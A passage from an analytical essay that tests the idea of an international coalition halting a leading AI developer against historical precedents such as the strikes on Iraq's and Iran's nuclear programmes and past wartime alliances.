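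In the condition for a preventive attack, this would mean the expected loss from the leader's rise (L) explains more than the cost of striking (K). But individual cases suggest cost can still be decisive. American officials decided against bombing Chinese nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994 partly because they thought the military cost was too high. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta and then called it off, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. Perhaps governments plan an attack because they fear the target, then decide whether to go ahead based on the cost.

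The target's relations with the attacker also matter. Fuhrmann finds attacks much more likely between countries that have fought each other, and every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. An attack on an ally's nuclear programme is almost unthinkable, so the record gives little reason to expect European or East Asian allies to strike American data centres. It is less informative about what China or Russia might do.

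Fuhrmann's survey also contains no successful attack on the nuclear sites of a state that already had nuclear weapons. Some American officials proposed one against the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered one against China in 1969. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, but they landed far from it. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, so the strikes on Iraq and Syria may make sabotage against either look easier and safer than it would be.

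#### Iraq's reactor

Iraq shows how a state can continue its nuclear program after losing its main facility. Iran rejected an approach from Israel in 1977, when Iran and Iraq were not at war. In September 1980, days after Iraq invaded, Iranian aircraft attacked the Osiraq research reactor near Baghdad but did only minor damage. Israel destroyed the reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

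France had supplied Iraq's reactor for peaceful use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting it. This did not reassure Israel, which had fought Iraq in two earlier wars. The head of the agency called Israel's raid on the reactor an attack on the inspection system as well. Inspections can therefore fail to prevent an attack if the attacker thinks the target will evade them.

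Scholars still dispute how much time the raid gained. It kept Iraq from using the reactor to make plutonium, but Iraq also developed ways to enrich uranium. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft heavily damaged some of Iraq's nuclear plants and missed others, sometimes because the United States did not know they existed. The United States struck again in 1993, and again with Britain in 1998. Counting Iran's first raid, states attacked Iraqi nuclear facilities in five separate campaigns over 18 years. A coalition that plans to sabotage an AI leader should expect to do so repeatedly if the leader is determined to rebuild.

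#### Iran

The UN Security Council began imposing sanctions on Iran in 2006. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, which greatly increased the economic pressure.

In 2015, Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, limited its uranium stockpile and accepted close inspection, and the other countries lifted sanctions in return. The main limits were due to expire after 10 to 15 years, so the agreement could at best provide a long delay.

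Its effect was close to what Gan's model requires. The time Iran would have needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb rose to about a year, similar to the 12-month response window in Gan's main example. The limits on centrifuges also kept that time from shrinking, as a limit on chips would in the model.

The agreement also depended on one pivotal member, the United States, which withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The other five powers stayed in but could not give Iran the trade it had expected, because their companies feared American penalties. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, not far in technical terms from the roughly 90% used in weapons.

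Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The powers that had negotiated together in 2015 no longer agreed on what to do, and UN sanctions returned that September over Russian and Chinese objections.

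The strikes destroyed equipment, but they also left outsiders knowing less about what remained, which is a serious problem for a coalition that may need to detect a secret programme later. The agreement added less than a year of warning time, but inspectors could see whether Iran was using that time to move toward a weapon. An attack on an AI project could also leave outsiders knowing less if the leader moved its surviving chips to hidden sites and expelled the inspectors.

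### Former enemies who joined forces

MIRI expects the danger from superintelligence to bring rivals together and offers seven historical coalitions as evidence. For each one, the table below adds what the enemy had already done when the coalition formed and what later happened to the partnership.

| Coalition | What the enemy had already done | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Greek city-states against Persia, 481–479 BC | Invaded Greece once and prepared to do so again | Athens built an empire and fought Sparta |
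| Spain, Venice and the Papal States against the Ottomans, 1571–73 | Invaded Venetian Cyprus | Venice made a separate peace |
| Britain, France, Sardinia and the Ottomans against Russia, 1854–56 | Occupied Ottoman vassal territory | Russia accepted naval limits, then rejected them in 1870 |
| Allies in the First World War | Invaded Serbia, Belgium and France | Russia left the war early, and Italy and Japan later joined Germany |
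| Allies in the Second World War | Conquered much of Europe | The Cold War began |
| Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan | Seized Manchuria | The civil war resumed |
| Coalition against Islamic State, 2014–19 | Captured Mosul | Turkey attacked Kurdish forces that had fought on the same side |

These cases show that governments can cooperate despite deep hostility. Russia and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War nine years after fighting each other, and the United States and Iran both fought Islamic State in Iraq. The cases also show that governments will accept enormous costs. At its peak, the Second World War effort took more than 40% of American economic output, far more than MIRI expects a halt to AI development to cost.

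The historical cases match AI less well on timing. In every row, the enemy had already used force, so the members could see what would happen if they did nothing. An AI coalition would have to form before the leader had done comparable harm. Some members of the historical coalitions waited until they were attacked themselves. The Soviet Union, for example, had a pact with Germany until Germany invaded it in 1941. France and Russia are a partial exception, as they had allied against Germany two decades before the First World War, but their alliance did not prevent the war.

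MIRI's list also includes only coalitions that formed, so it can't show how often rivals fail to unite. Even the Greek success had other causes. Many Greek cities stayed neutral or sided with Persia. In his chapter of the book he edited with Kaufman and Wohlforth, Richard Little finds that the sea between Asia and Greece was an important barrier to Persian expansion.

The Crimean War is the closest precedent for imposing limits on a leading power. The peace treaty of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a war fleet in the Black Sea. Russia rejected the limit 14 years later, when Prussia had defeated France and Britain was unwilling to fight over it alone. The limit lasted only while enough coalition members were able and willing to enforce it.

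MIRI accepts that superintelligence is a less clear and less external threat than an invading army, but expects the danger to become clearer with time. It also notes that the Allies planned the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods while still fighting. An AI coalition has even more reason to agree early on what its members may do after a halt, because several partnerships in the table turned into rivalries once the common enemy was gone.

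### Where the AI case differs

Speed is the most obvious difference. Four years passed between Israel's first approach to Iran about Iraq's nuclear programme and Israel's own attack on the reactor. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now doubles every nine months, and at that rate it would grow about 40-fold in four years. A coalition that took as long to find partners could face a very different leader by the time it acted.

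The threshold is also harder to identify for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and estimate how much more a bomb would require, but nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous AI. A rival's intentions are already difficult to judge when its nuclear plants have both civilian and military uses. AI chips also make intentions hard to judge, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a more capable system the next.

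The historical cases involve governments and armed movements, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. Kaufman and colleagues count an actor as part of an international system if it acts independently of others, especially if it controls military force. AI companies have no armies and answer to governments. A coalition could therefore try to persuade the leading company's own government to stop it, an option that didn't exist against Napoleon. But a company may have data centres, investors and customers in several countries, so an attack on it could hurt states outside the dispute, as the raid on Osiraq did when it killed a French civilian.

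Most past coalitions could also make military decisions without asking the state they opposed. If the United States is the leader, many states a coalition would need, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, depend on it for their defence. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, which can be a matter of degree. To the extent that Washington has such control over its allies, it could stop a coalition from forming by threatening to withdraw protection. If China is the leader, it has no comparable alliance system, and a coalition against it could use the American alliances instead of having to overcome them.
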